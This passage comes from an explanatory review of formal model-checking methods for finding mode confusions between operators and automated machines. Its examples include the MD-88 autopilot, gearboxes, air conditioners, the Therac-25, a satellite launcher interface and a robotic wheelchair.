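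*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) shows the same fault in a diagram. Its user model has three states: holding an altitude, climbing with a capture active, and climbing without one. The autopilot has two states for "capture active", one before the aircraft gets close to the target altitude and one after. Selecting vertical speed is harmless in the first but cancels the capture in the second. The gearbox has the same problem when its display reads "Low" for both low-1 and low-3.

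The MD-88's display, though, does differ between the two states, so a manual could in principle correct the user model by adding a rule that touching the vertical speed wheel cancels the capture once ALT CAP appears. No such rule would work for Degani and Heymann's autopilot, because its outcome depends on an altitude the display never retains. Even on the MD-88, the simulator flight suggests that the rule would be a poor safeguard, since the captain would have needed to apply it just after the display changed.

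Rushby knew the answer before he wrote the model, so this first counterexample shows only that the method can find a known surprise. The same is true of Palmer's (1999) result in *Murphi busts an altitude*. He built his own model of the pilot, autopilot and aircraft, and the check failed on the same sequence of events that had occurred in the simulator. Rushby's attempt to repair the autopilot is a better test of the method.

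### Three repairs

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already looked for error-prone features in a formal specification. Rushby recounts that they examined the MD-88 problem this way by hand, found the automatic change into altitude capture, and proposed keeping the capture armed until the autopilot is holding the selected altitude. Altitude capture would then be just a way of flying the last part of the climb, and changing the pitch mode would no longer cancel the instruction to stop at that altitude.

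Rushby made the equivalent changes to his model and ran the search again. The original surprise had gone, but Murφ reported a new one with only two events:

1. The pilot arms the capture.
2. The pilot presses the button to hold the present altitude.

With the repair, entering altitude hold disarms the capture at any altitude. The user model lacks this rule, so the pilot still expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude if it starts climbing again. Rushby inspected Leveson and Palmer's own specification and found the same problem. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals for the autopilot, but had not reported this conflict.

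There is more than one reasonable way to deal with it. The designers could leave the autopilot alone and teach pilots that altitude hold cancels a capture. Rushby instead assumed that altitude hold should only suspend the capture, which becomes active again when the pilot selects a climbing mode. He changed the machine model accordingly, and a third surprise appeared:

1. The pilot arms the capture.
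2. The aircraft gets close to the altitude, and the autopilot enters altitude capture.
3. The pilot presses the capture button again to cancel.

The second press disarms the capture, but the pitch mode is still altitude capture, so the aircraft levels off anyway. This is the reverse of the original surprise and probably less dangerous. Rushby did not think the best solution was obvious. For simplicity, he made the autopilot ignore the capture button while in altitude capture.

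This version passed. Murφ found 7 reachable states and fired its rules 41 times, because it tried all six kinds of event in each state except for the one press of the button that the autopilot now ignores.

The pass depends on the assumption that the pilot knows the button does nothing during altitude capture, even though the rest of the user model does not distinguish that stage from the earlier climb. Rushby wrote this exception into a rule that the machine and the user model share, so pressing the button during capture changes neither of them. A pilot who did not know about the exception and pressed the button would wrongly believe that the capture was off, and that mismatch would be an augmenting state. A display could solve the problem by showing when the button does nothing, but the model that passed does not include one.

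Leveson and Palmer were also concerned that the repaired autopilot might switch rapidly back and forth between pitch modes, since a pilot could select vertical speed near the target altitude and the autopilot could immediately return to altitude capture. The search cannot settle this concern. Rushby's model allows the sequence, but the search does not flag it as an error because the pilot's expectation remains correct throughout.

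Even with these reservations, the search proved most useful for testing repairs. Each change took minutes to make and a quarter of a second to test, and two of them removed one surprise but exposed another. Two experts studying the same few modes had missed the second surprise.

### A forgetful pilot

So far the user model has had a perfect memory. Rushby relaxed this assumption by adding a "whoops" event, which can happen at any time and reverses what the pilot expects. It represents a pilot who is sure the capture is on when it is off, or vice versa. The check then inevitably failed in many places.

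He then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action and adopt whatever it indicates. He also relaxed the check to require agreement only after each action by the pilot, rather than in every state, reasoning that this is when the pilot needs to predict what will follow. With these changes, Murφ found no errors. The pilot's expectation can still be wrong when the aircraft gets close to the selected altitude after a lapse of memory, but the pilot corrects it at the next look at the light.

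Rushby concludes that the repaired design will not surprise a forgetful pilot who follows the light, or a pilot with a good memory who does not. The check shows how a display can be tested before anyone builds it. In the model, however, looking at the light and acting on it are a single step, so nothing can change in between. On the simulator flight something did change in between, and the pilot's glance at the display did not help him. The repaired autopilot avoids this problem because getting close to the altitude no longer disarms the capture, but a similar gap between looking and acting could matter in other designs.

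All these results are about Rushby's model, and he says he has no idea whether it accurately represents the real DC-9 or MD-88. There is some reason to think it does not. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports that on the MD-80, the family that includes the MD-88, the autopilot's vertical speed mode does not capture the selected altitude. The designers reasoned that this mode commands a constant rate of climb or descent and has no logical connection with a target altitude. In Rushby's model, however, a climb in vertical speed mode does stop if the capture is armed. In both accounts, though, pilots who adjusted the vertical speed to smooth out a level-off removed the altitude they had selected.

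### Looking for suspicious features instead

Seven states cover only a small part of an autopilot. In a 2004 report quoted by AeroSafety World (2008), Boeing researchers put the number of thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner at about 25. Writing a user model for all of them would take a lot of work, and the analyst might guess wrong about what pilots expect. Joshi and colleagues tried a method that needs no user model: they searched a specification for suspicious features like those on Leveson's list.

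They studied a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's position, speed and altitude with the desired values and generates commands to reduce the difference. The specification was representative rather than taken from a particular aircraft. They used NuSMV, a model checker, and PVS, a program that helps an analyst construct mathematical proofs.

They used both tools for exploration, starting with statements they expected to be false, such as "there is no way to enter this mode", rather than properties that ought to hold. Each counterexample showed a way to enter the mode. They added it to the statement as an exception and checked again until the statement was true, which meant the list of exceptions was complete.

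One mode examined was Roll, which the pilot never selects directly. The system falls back on it when another mode ends, so it can be reached in many ways. People familiar with the specification listed nineteen. The first attempts to prove that each of these led to Roll often failed because the description had left something out. For example, pressing a certain switch led to Roll only if neither the pilot nor the copilot pressed the heading switch at the same time. Once the nineteen descriptions were correct, the attempt to prove that there were no other ways also failed, and revealed two more. None of the twenty-one was surprising in retrospect, but nobody had managed to list them all.

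They also worked out everything that each switch does. The flight director, which draws guidance cues on the pilot's display, has a switch that looks like a simple on/off control. It has no effect on the autopilot. Its effect on the mode labels at the top of the display is complicated. If the labels are off, the switch turns them on. If they are on, it turns them off only when all of these conditions hold:

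- This pilot's flight director was on.
- The other pilot's flight director is off.
- The autopilot is disengaged.
- The aircraft is not flying too fast.

The pilot can see or hear all of this except the state of the other flight director, which appears only on the other pilot's display. Joshi and colleagues call this a hidden mode, meaning that the system's response depends on a condition it does not indicate to the pilot. They doubt this one would cause much confusion, but the same procedure would find more serious cases.

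Their study also shows that a display can label every mode on the designer's list and still leave out something that affects the next command. They proved that any two states with different modes look different to the pilot, but their definition of "different modes" includes this pilot's flight director and not the other one. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the hidden mode involving the flight director switch.

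Bolton and colleagues' objection to checks that leave out the user applies here, because the search cannot show which of the twenty-one ways into Roll would surprise a pilot. The two-model check avoids that objection, but it finds only disagreements with the user model the analyst has chosen. In Degani and Heymann's autopilot, the manual's model and the folk model revealed opposite surprises, and an analyst who tried only one model would have missed the other surprise. The two-model check would also have missed the two overlooked ways into Roll unless someone had first put Roll into a user model.

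Rodriguez and colleagues used both approaches on a flight management system. They based their example on the pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner but invented many of the details, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft. They compared a user model from the guide with a specification of the software and found that the two gave different conditions for changing from cruise to an early descent. They also looked for suspicious features and found an automatic mode change during descent. If the aircraft is going too fast as it approaches an altitude where a speed limit applies, the system stops the descent and levels off until the speed is three knots below the limit. The pilot sees a message that the aircraft has exceeded the speed limit, but the mode display does not change. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing when the descent stops and resumes. The mode would still change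 automatically, but the pilot would be more likely to notice.

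## Can the smallest adequate user model be computed?

Rushby repaired his model of the MD-88 autopilot one change at a time, rerunning the search after each change. Heymann and Degani wanted to spare designers this trial and error. Their method takes the machine model and the specification classes and computes the smallest user model that passes the check. The designer can then plan the display and the manual around that model.

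The method merges machine states that the user can safely treat as one. An analyst may merge two states if they belong to the same specification class and allow the same commands. Both conditions must also hold for every pair of states reachable from them by the same sequence of events. Otherwise, two states that look alike now could lead to different results later.

### Merging the states of the gearbox

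The analyst makes a table of all pairs of states and crosses out the pairs whose states have to stay separate. Combéfis traces this technique to a 1959 paper by Paull and Unger.

The gearbox's eight states form 28 pairs. The analyst first crosses out every pair whose states belong to different classes. For each remaining pair, the analyst checks where each shared event leads from the two states, and crosses out the pair if any of these events leads to a pair already crossed out. The analyst repeats this check until no more pairs can be crossed out.

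| Pairs | Number | Can they merge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in different classes | 21 | No | The driver has to tell the classes apart |
| low-3 with low-1 or low-2 | 2 | No | An upward push leads to High from low-3 but to Medium from the others |
| low-1 with low-2 | 1 | No | An up-shift leads to low-2 and low-3, which cannot merge |
| medium-1 with medium-2 | 1 | Yes | Both respond to the lever in the same way |
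| high-1, high-2 and high-3 with each other | 3 | Yes | All three respond to the lever in the same way |

Of the pairs that fail, the analyst crosses out low-1 and low-2 last. An upward push from either state leads to Medium, so at first they seem interchangeable. The analyst can cross out the pair only after finding that low-2 and low-3 must stay separate.

The High pairs depend on one another. For instance, high-1 and high-2 can merge only if high-2 and high-3 can, because an up-shift leads from the first pair to the second. A down-shift leads from the second pair back to the first, so the second also depends on the first. No event leads from any of the High pairs to a crossed-out pair, so none of them is crossed out.

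The four surviving pairs give a user model with five states: one for Medium, one for High and three for Low. The failed Low-A and Low-B display needed this model, and the analyst has found it without proposing any display. Automatic shifts within Medium or High do not change the user model's state, so the driver never needs to know about them and the display can omit them. Every shift within Low does change the state, so the display has to distinguish three versions of Low or at least signal those shifts.

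Larger machines can be harder to reduce because the groups of compatible states may overlap. The analyst then has to choose groups that together include every machine state, and each event must lead from all the members of a chosen group into a single chosen group. In a seven-state example from Combéfis, three groups are enough to include every state, but one event leads from the members of one group into two different groups. The smallest valid choice is all four groups. A program guaranteed to find the smallest choice may have to try every combination, which can take exponentially more time as the number of states grows.

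### What full control requires

In *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, Combéfis and Pecheur (2009) generalize the same idea. They call the user model a "mental model". Heymann and Degani ask whether the user can predict the machine's next class, but Combéfis and Pecheur ask whether the user knows which commands are available and is prepared for whatever the machine may do, a property they call full control.

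Take any sequence of commands and observations that both the machine and the user model allow. Suppose that it can leave the machine in state *q* and the user model in state *p*. Let *C* stand for the set of commands possible in a state and *O* for the set of observations possible there. The user model gives full control if, after every such sequence:

*C*(*p*) = *C*(*q*) and *O*(*q*) ⊆ *O*(*p*)

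The user model must have exactly the same commands as the machine, but it may include observations that the machine cannot currently produce. Combéfis points out that an observation missing from the user model could be a hazard alarm, whereas an extra one matters only to a user who is waiting for it.

Full control does not guarantee that the user knows the machine's mode. For example, a gearbox might let the driver push the lever up or down in every state, even when the push has no effect. A user model with a single state would then give full control, because both commands are always available and the model can allow every observation. The driver would know that the lever moves but not which level is engaged.

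Combéfis and Pecheur therefore add a separate requirement, mode preservation. After every sequence that both models allow, the machine's mode must match the mode in the user model. Mode preservation is not enough by itself either. They give a user model for the original gearbox that has only two states for Low. It does not allow two up-shifts followed by an upward push, although the gearbox does, so it fails to give full control. It still preserves modes because the comparison covers only sequences that both models allow, and a manual that described no events would pass for the same reason.

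### When uncertainty does no harm

Users can have full control of a machine without being able to predict everything it does. In one of Combéfis's examples, a vending machine responds to a coin by either serving coffee or alerting the customer that it is empty. The customer does not know which will happen, but has nothing to do until one of them does. A user model with one state that allows both observations is enough.

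Uncertainty about commands is different because the user has to act before it is resolved. In another of Combéfis's examples, a television decoder tries to connect to the internet after the user switches it on. The button for selecting the first channel works only if the connection succeeds, and no signal shows the user whether it has. The user therefore can't learn from any manual whether the button will work. The designer can solve this by adding a light or sound that indicates a connection.

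A full-control user model exists only if all the machine states that could follow the same sequence of commands and observations allow the same commands. If two of these states allowed different commands, no single user-model state could match both. If the condition holds, the analyst can build a full-control user model from the sets of possible machine states described earlier. Each set becomes one user-model state, with the commands its members share and all the observations that any of them can produce. This model may be far from the smallest.

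A machine fails this test if a hidden event, such as a timeout, can remove an available command, because the user cannot know whether the command is still there. Combéfis grants that a well-trained operator could use such a machine safely by avoiding any command that might be gone. Full control still rules the machine out, because it requires the user to know about every function at every moment.

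### Splitting groups of states

Combéfis and Pecheur compute the user model by splitting groups of states instead of merging pairs. Their program first groups all the states that allow the same commands and, if the user has to track modes, have the same mode. It then splits any group in which the same event leads from different members into different groups, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. Each remaining group becomes one state of the user model.

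For the gearbox, the starting groups are Low, Medium and High. An upward push from Low leads to Medium or High, so the program separates low-3 from low-1 and low-2. An up-shift from low-1 leads to low-2, which is in the same group, but an up-shift from low-2 leads to low-3, which is now in a different group. The program therefore separates low-1 from low-2. No other group needs splitting, and the result is the same five-state model that the table of pairs gave.

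This procedure is flawed. In 2009, Combéfis and Pecheur wrongly assumed that if state A can merge with state B, and B with C, then A can merge with C. An invented washing machine illustrates the counterexample in Combéfis's 2013 thesis. Its cotton and wool programmes both end with a beep. After the beep, the user can only spin the cotton load and can only drain the wool load, so the user model has to keep the two programmes separate. A third programme never beeps. Because a user model may include observations that never happen, it can merge this programme with either of the others, but not with both.

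There are therefore two equally small user models for this washing machine, and the program has to choose where to put the silent programme. In more complicated machines, a bad choice can make the user model larger than necessary, or make the program wrongly report that no full-control model exists. Suppose one button starts either the silent programme or the wool programme, and the user cannot tell which. If the program has grouped silent with cotton, the button leads into two different groups and the program reports that no full-control model exists, although grouping silent with wool would have worked. Trying every grouping avoids these false reports but can take exponentially longer. For some machines, no division of the states into separate groups gives the smallest model.

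### Learning the model by asking questions

Another method builds the user model from nothing. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Learning system abstractions for human operators*, based it on L\*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. One program, the learner, sends questions to another, the teacher, which works out the answers from the machine model. Each question is whether the user model should allow a certain sequence of commands and observations. There are three possible answers:

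- **Yes**, if the machine can go through the sequence. An example for the gearbox is two up-shifts followed by an upward push.
- **No**, if the sequence contains a command that the machine might not accept at that point, such as a downward push in Low.
- **Either**, if the sequence contains an observation that the machine would never produce at that point, such as an automatic down-shift from low-1.

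Once the learner has enough answers, it builds a candidate model, which the teacher compares with the machine model. If the two conflict, the teacher returns a counterexample, and the learner asks more questions and builds another candidate. The "either" answers allow the model to be small because the learner can settle each of them in whichever way saves states. The teacher can answer reliably because it has a complete model of the machine, which nobody has for a trained AI system.

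In their 2011 comparison, Combéfis and colleagues found that neither learning nor splitting was clearly better. Learning could handle more types of machine, and it produced a counterexample when no full-control model existed.

Combéfis later timed the two methods on seven models, and splitting was faster on all of them. Splitting reduced the largest, an air conditioner with 194,400 states, in 49 seconds. Learning did not finish within the limits of 15 minutes and four gigabytes of memory. To save time, the splitting program did not try alternative groupings, but it still found the smallest model in these tests, so its known flaws did not affect these examples. Seven models are too few to show how often those flaws would matter in practice.

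### An air conditioner and an autopilot

The table shows how far researchers have reduced several machine models. It includes transitions because each one is a rule the user would have to know.

| Machine | States in the machine model | States in the user model | Transitions in the user model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Air conditioner, 2009 model | 154 | 27 | 150 |
| Video recorder | 3,352 | 2 | 9 |
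| Part of an autopilot prototype | 7,680 | 25 | 180 |
| Air conditioner, later model with two settings each for temperature and humidity | 13,608 | 222 | 834 |
| Air conditioner, later model with five settings each | 194,400 | 1,080 | 4,500 |

Combéfis and Pecheur based their 2009 model on the user manual of a real air conditioner. It can be off, cool the air, control humidity or just run the fan. When cooling, it switches itself on and off to keep the room at the chosen temperature. The reduction merged the states in which the machine is cooling with those in which it is waiting. These states differ only in whether the user will next notice the machine switching off or on, neither of which the user controls. The user model also leaves out fan speed and the swing of the air vents.

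A user model that gives full control of the air conditioner must include the chosen temperature if, as in this machine model, the "up" and "down" buttons are unavailable at some temperatures. A user who did not know the setting would not know which buttons work. Combéfis and Pecheur show that a smaller model without the temperature still preserves modes but no longer gives full control. They also point out that the same air conditioner can be described with buttons that the user can always press but that sometimes have no effect. The smaller user model then gives full control as well.

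*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) describes a harder test, using a prototype that partly models the autopilot of a Boeing 777. Designers had built the prototype in ADEPT, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center for trying out interfaces early in development. Its behaviour is set out in 38 logic tables, which list the conditions for each change and what the change does. The tables fall into three main groups, for the aircraft's sideways movement, vertical movement and airspeed.

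The 2009 method dealt only with events, but ADEPT describes a machine by the values of its variables, some of which the pilot can see. Combéfis and colleagues therefore extended the method so that a rule in the user model can depend on what the display shows, such as whether a certain indicator is lit. They assumed that the pilot reads the display and acts in a single step, as Rushby did with his forgetful pilot, and does not remember what it showed before.

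Machine models grow quickly as their variables take more values. Increasing the air conditioner's settings for temperature and humidity from two to five made its machine model about 14 times as large. The complete autopilot prototype has many variables with many possible values and was too large to analyse, so Combéfis and colleagues analysed it in parts and replaced unlimited ranges of numbers with a few values. One part had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions, and they reduced it to a user model with 25 states and 180 transitions.

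Analyzing the tables in parts takes extra effort, and an analysis that covers only some of them could miss a surprise that depends on the others. The altitude-capture problems in the previous section came from interactions between settings, such as a pitch mode and an armed capture. Finding an adequate user model for each part therefore does not show that a pilot who learned all of them could predict the whole autopilot.

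### What a failed computation reveals

If no adequate user model exists, the designer can learn why from the attempt to compute one. To look for mode confusion in this way, Combéfis adds to every machine state an imaginary command named after the state's mode. States in different modes then have different commands, so a user who is unsure of the mode is also unsure which commands are available, which the method already detects.

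Combéfis tried this on the Therac-25, the radiation therapy machine with the hidden eight-second delay. The computation failed on a short sequence in which the operator selects X-rays, confirms and fires. The machine then resets its beam without displaying the change, so the operator cannot know whether the beam is still set to X-rays or not set at all. When Combéfis made the reset visible, the computation produced a user model with 12 states.

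That version of the model assumed that the operator could perceive the end of the eight-second delay. When Combéfis hid it, the computation failed again. In the new counterexample, the operator selects X-rays, goes back and selects the electron beam, then goes back and selects X-rays again. The beam may now be set to either, depending on whether eight seconds have passed. Combéfis already knew about the accidents, so this tests whether the method can recover a known fault. But unlike Bolton and colleagues in their search of the same machine, he did not have to specify which beam setting was dangerous.

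The computation failed on the table that governs the airspeed modes in the Boeing 777 prototype and returned a sequence of events, which Combéfis and colleagues traced by hand to the faulty entries. They describe the problem, which was not known beforehand, as a potential mode confusion. The prototype is partial, so this is not evidence of a fault in the aircraft, but ADEPT is meant to find such problems before anyone builds the system.

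### Is the smallest model the easiest to learn?

Combéfis argues that a larger user model is harder to memorise and use. He proposes using the number of states to measure how hard a machine is to control, so that designers could compare alternatives. This measure is plausible for comparing two versions of the same design that an analyst has modelled in the same way. His experiments measure model sizes and computing times, not whether people learn the smaller models faster.

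The number of states may not be a good general measure of how hard a machine is to use, partly because it depends heavily on how the analyst describes the machine. The 2009 model of the air conditioner led to 27 user-model states and the later one to 1,080, even though both represent the same appliance with five temperature settings. The 40-fold increase doesn't mean that the appliance became harder to use.

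The number also depends on how much work the display does. Combéfis computed three user models for a microwave oven:

- With nothing visible, the user model has eight states.
- If the user can see whether the door is open, it has four.
- If the user can instead see whether the oven is idle, cooking, being programmed or having its clock set, it has two.

The two-state model leaves the user with less to remember but more to read from the display, because its rules include conditions such as "Start works when the oven is being programmed". Reading a clear display is usually easier than remembering what has happened, so the change may well be an improvement. But the drop from eight states to two exaggerates the improvement, because the conditions have moved into the rules. Similarly, the autopilot model's 25 states understate its complexity, because it also has 180 transitions.

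The smallest model can also be unhelpful. Combéfis describes a machine with no commands that produces one of two signals and then stops. Its smallest full-control user model has one state, in which either signal can occur any number of times. A user who learned this model could never give a wrong command, because the machine has no commands, but might wait indefinitely for a second signal. A slightly larger model would be more accurate and probably no harder to understand. A manual for the made-up washing machine could also save a state by describing the silent programme together with wool, but readers might reasonably wonder what the two have in common.

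The size of the smallest adequate user model is useful mainly as a lower limit. If that model has five states, any manual that describes only four situations must fail somewhere, however clear it is. A designer who thinks five states are too many has to change the machine, the display or the task.

### From models to manuals

Combéfis suggests using computed user models as the basis for manuals and training courses. Full control is too demanding for a first lesson, because it requires the user to know every command. He therefore considers a weaker version that lets the user model leave out commands, provided the machine accepts all those it includes. A lesson could then teach a few functions and leave the rest for later. It would still have to cover every observation, such as an alarm, that might occur while the learner uses those functions.

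He also used the check to correct an existing manual. He took a microwave oven from a published software example, translated part of its written instructions into a state machine and tested whether they gave full control. Each time the instructions failed, he corrected them and ran the check again.

The first failure was minor. The passage did not mention that the user can open the door before doing anything else, but the instructions explain this elsewhere. The next two were real omissions. The instructions left out the signal that cooking has finished, and they did not explain that the Stop button works while the user is entering a cooking time.

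The last failure was an error in the instructions. In the counterexample, the user presses the button for one minute of cooking, opens the door and closes it again. According to one passage in the instructions, the user then has to press Start to continue, but in the machine model, the oven starts cooking again as soon as the door closes. Another passage describes this correctly, but a user who had read only the first could close the door expecting the oven to stay off.

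## Does the user model match what people believe?

The two-model check relies on an analyst's written user model. Combéfis could correct the microwave's instructions because he had the text, but he had no similar record of what a cook remembers of them a year later. If people's beliefs differ from the user model, a design can pass the check and still surprise them, or fail it without causing trouble.

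### Where user models come from

Manuals and training material are the easiest source to obtain, and Degani and colleagues used them for their autopilot. They show what pilots learned in training but not what they still remember. Another source is expert judgement, which Rushby used for his folk model of the same autopilot. That case showed that the choice of source can determine what the check finds.

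Analysts can also ask users. Bolton and colleagues describe a proposal by Crow and colleagues in which analysts build a first model from questionnaires, then simplify or refine it, running a model checker each time, until they reach the smallest model that does not lead to mode confusion. People could safely hold this final model, but it may no longer be the one they described in the questionnaire. Finding out what people really believe takes more work. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, call extracting a user model from an individual "notoriously difficult and expensive" and point to a study by Cañas and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 115 people and used several different tasks to draw out what they knew.

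Javaux suggested in 2002 that analysts could instead predict how knowledge decays. According to Bolton and colleagues, his method starts with a model of everything the operator needs to know. Javaux then estimated how often operators use each piece and let the rarely used ones degrade, following a theory of implicit learning (learning from repeated experience without deliberate study). For an autopilot, this method produced a plausible but imperfect user model that led to mode confusion in rare conditions.

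The semi-automatic gearbox shows why this might happen. Suppose a driver nearly always pushes the lever up from low-1 or low-2. The driver keeps seeing that Low leads to Medium and rarely uses the rule for low-3. If the driver forgets that rule, the simpler model that remains still works on almost every trip. A user model taken from the manual is therefore likely to overstate people's knowledge most in unusual situations, where they have had the least practice.

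### A launch-control manual as a state machine

A manual can also have gaps. In *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues turned the operating manual of a safety-critical system into a formal model. The system, which tests and prepares a Brazilian satellite launcher on the ground, had been in use for more than 15 years and was due for replacement. The institute responsible for it wanted a precise record of how the interface should behave, to judge later versions against.

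The published example covers one of the system's six workstations. The team modelled four of the 23 panels on its screen in detail. When a reading leaves its normal range, the display shows a yellow alert, or a red alarm if the reading is further out. The button that opens the panel also changes colour. The team translated the manual's sentences into rules one by one. For instance, one sentence describes when a reading should blink yellow, and the matching rule lists the reading's limits, whether the reading is critical, and whether it is already in an alarm state.

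The resulting model had about eight million reachable states, and checking the properties took less than five minutes. A master's student with some training in formal methods, but none in human-computer interaction, spent six months building this model, a model of a second workstation and several variants. The student spent much of that time studying the manual and comparing modelling approaches.

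To check that the model behaved sensibly, the team first tested the claim that a reading can never go directly from normal to red, which they expected to be false. The model checker returned a counterexample, as expected, but in it the reading turned red when it was only in an alert condition, which conflicted with the team's understanding of the manual. They traced the problem to the manual, which did not properly cover alerts on non-critical readings. If such an alert can occur, an operator could see something on the screen that the manual does not explain. After discussing this with the system's operator, the team added non-critical alerts to the model.

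Two other checks also failed, but these failures mattered less. The panel's button does not always change colour when a new alert occurs, because another reading may already have turned it yellow. The operator can also switch off the accompanying beep. Operators said the colour is meant only as a general call for attention. The help panel was also unavailable from the five panels that make up the lock screen, login sequence and logout screen. Experts who looked at the logout case thought it sensible to have no help there.

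Campos and colleagues examined the manual's description of the system without comparing it with the running software. They could therefore find missing information but not a clear, complete rule that was wrong. Their findings probably reflect operators' beliefs better than similar findings about a household appliance would reflect its users' beliefs, because operators of this system follow set procedures and explore little outside them. Much of what they know about unusual alerts may come from the manual.

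### Can anyone write down a mental model?

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave several reasons to doubt that a formal user model matches what people believe. According to Bolton and colleagues' summary, he observed that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to run in the head. They can also be unscientific, they lack firm boundaries, so people mix up similar devices, and people leave things out to save effort. A state machine has none of these weaknesses, since its transitions stay fixed and it is kept separate from models of other devices.

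Interviews don't settle the question either, because people may believe one thing and act on another. Bredereke and Lankenau also distinguish a user's long-term knowledge from the part the user draws on during a task. Some of Sarter and Woods's pilots, for instance, knew things about the automatic throttle that they did not use in flight. To predict what happens in the cockpit, the analyst would have to write down the knowledge the pilots were using at the time, which is harder to obtain than their long-term knowledge.

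Even a correct mental model does not help a user who misses what the machine is doing. Hourizi and Johnson, whose criticism Bredereke and Lankenau report, argue that people tend to notice evidence for the mode they already assume and overlook evidence against it. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) add that engineers can model a machine because they design it, but a model of a person must include psychological and social influences that are hard to formalise. Researchers find workload, trust and boredom useful for predicting performance, but difficult to define precisely or measure directly.

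Bredereke and Lankenau accept that any written mental model will be imperfect, but argue that a problem found with a generic model, such as one based on training material, may recur with other people, so designers should look for its cause. They quote Rushby's view that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately, rather than from one operator's peculiar false belief.

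A telephone example from Bredereke, which Bolton and colleagues retell, makes this reply more convincing. Someone talking to a friend who needs urgent help puts the friend on hold and calls an emergency operator. The caller then wants to put the operator on hold and pass on instructions to the friend, but the phone does not allow this for emergency calls. Most people with call waiting could easily form the belief behind this failure, that callers can put anyone on hold.

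The reply works best for designs that fail with every user model, such as the gearbox display that shows only the level, because an analyst can identify them without knowing what drivers believe. It works less well when one user model fails and another passes, because the result then depends on which model people hold. A pass gives the least assurance, since it covers only users who know and apply every rule in the model.

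### One driver's beliefs about a wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau tried the check on a mental model in the strict sense, one particular person's beliefs. Their machine was Rolland, an electric wheelchair with a computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The driver steers with a joystick, and the computer brakes or steers around obstacles. It projects the path indicated by the joystick, and the side on which that path passes an obstacle determines which way the wheelchair goes. If the driver aims straight at an object, the computer treats this as an intention to approach it.

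The designers had already foreseen that drivers might not notice the wheelchair had gone around an obstacle and would keep holding the joystick forward, which would unexpectedly send them in a new direction. The wheelchair therefore steers back to its original heading afterward unless the driver moves the joystick.

To compare the wheelchair with the driver's beliefs, Bredereke and Lankenau used refinement, a relation that computer scientists use to test whether a program meets its specification. Here the driver's expectations are the specification, and the wheelchair as the driver perceives it has to meet them. The comparison uses two sets. A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform next. If *P* is the perceived machine and *S* is what the driver expects, *P* refines *S* when:

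*traces*(*P*) ⊆ *traces*(*S*) and *failures*(*P*) ⊆ *failures*(*S*)

The first condition means that nothing happens that the driver thought impossible. The second means that the machine never fails to do something the driver was counting on. For instance, a caller who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and a phone that gives either one meets this expectation. A phone that itself starts to ring breaks the first condition, and one that stays silent breaks the second.

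*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) defines an automation surprise as a failure of refinement between the full descriptions of the perceived machine and the driver's expectations. A mode confusion is a failure of refinement between simplified versions of these descriptions that keep only what matters for safety. For example, the simplified wheelchair model replaces speed commands from −42 to 84 centimetres per second with standstill, slow and fast. Similarly, two states in which the wheels are about to turn to 30 or 35 degrees belong to one mode if the difference does not affect obstacle avoidance. This definition is broader than the usual one because it counts every safety-relevant surprise as a mode confusion.

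Refinement is also more lenient than Heymann and Degani's test. Their test rejects the gearbox display that shows only the level, even if the manual lists both Medium and High as possible results of an upward push. Refinement accepts it, because drivers who know that either could happen are not surprised by either. A driver who expects anything at any moment would pass with every machine. Bredereke and Lankenau separately advise designers to avoid such uncertainty, since keeping track of several possibilities can overload the user. But avoiding surprise is too low a standard for someone who has to choose a command.

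The mental model came from Lankenau himself, who had driven the wheelchair extensively. He had also seen its source code, but said he did not use this knowledge while driving. He wrote down his beliefs before the pair went back to the code to build the machine model. They also described what a driver's senses can detect and, separately, what the driver believes about those senses.

The exercise revealed three mismatches, the first while they were still writing the models:

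- **An obstacle out of sight.** On a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards and may come close to something behind the driver's head. The computer reacts, but the driver sees no reason for the change. In one counterexample, the driver is watching an obstacle at a safe distance when the wheelchair stops for a closer one that he cannot see.
- **Senses of different speeds.** The driver feels the joystick move at once but takes longer to feel the wheelchair accelerate. He can therefore give a second command before noticing any response to the first. Bredereke and Lankenau did not consider this serious at 6 kilometres per hour.
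- **Steering while stationary.** Lankenau believed that the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped. In fact, the driver can turn them while it is standing still. A driver who does not know this may start moving before setting a sharp enough angle, and be unable to get past an obstacle.

The last of these is the best evidence that the method can find false beliefs people actually hold. Lankenau was an expert who had read the code, yet he applied a rule from ordinary driving to a case where it did not hold. Rushby calls this inferential simplification. A user model based on the code or a complete manual would have contained the correct rule, so the check would have found nothing wrong.

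Some of the repairs are less convincing. Bredereke and Lankenau corrected the steering belief by refreshing Lankenau's knowledge, which is harder to do for every customer. For the hidden obstacle, they proposed a light that comes on when the computer is avoiding something or steering back. In the model, however, they removed the mismatch by giving the driver accurate knowledge of what he cannot see. He then expects that the wheelchair may stop for no visible reason, so a stop no longer counts as a surprise, but he can't predict it any better. They acknowledge that such knowledge has little potential for avoiding mode confusion.

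With these changes, and assuming the user's senses were fast enough, the model checker found no further mismatches. Each search covered roughly 100,000 states. The result holds for one expert, and only while his beliefs stay the same. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that the analysis cannot reveal problems specific to novices, and that their informal interview probably did not capture his mental model exactly.

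### Skipping a step on a pain pump

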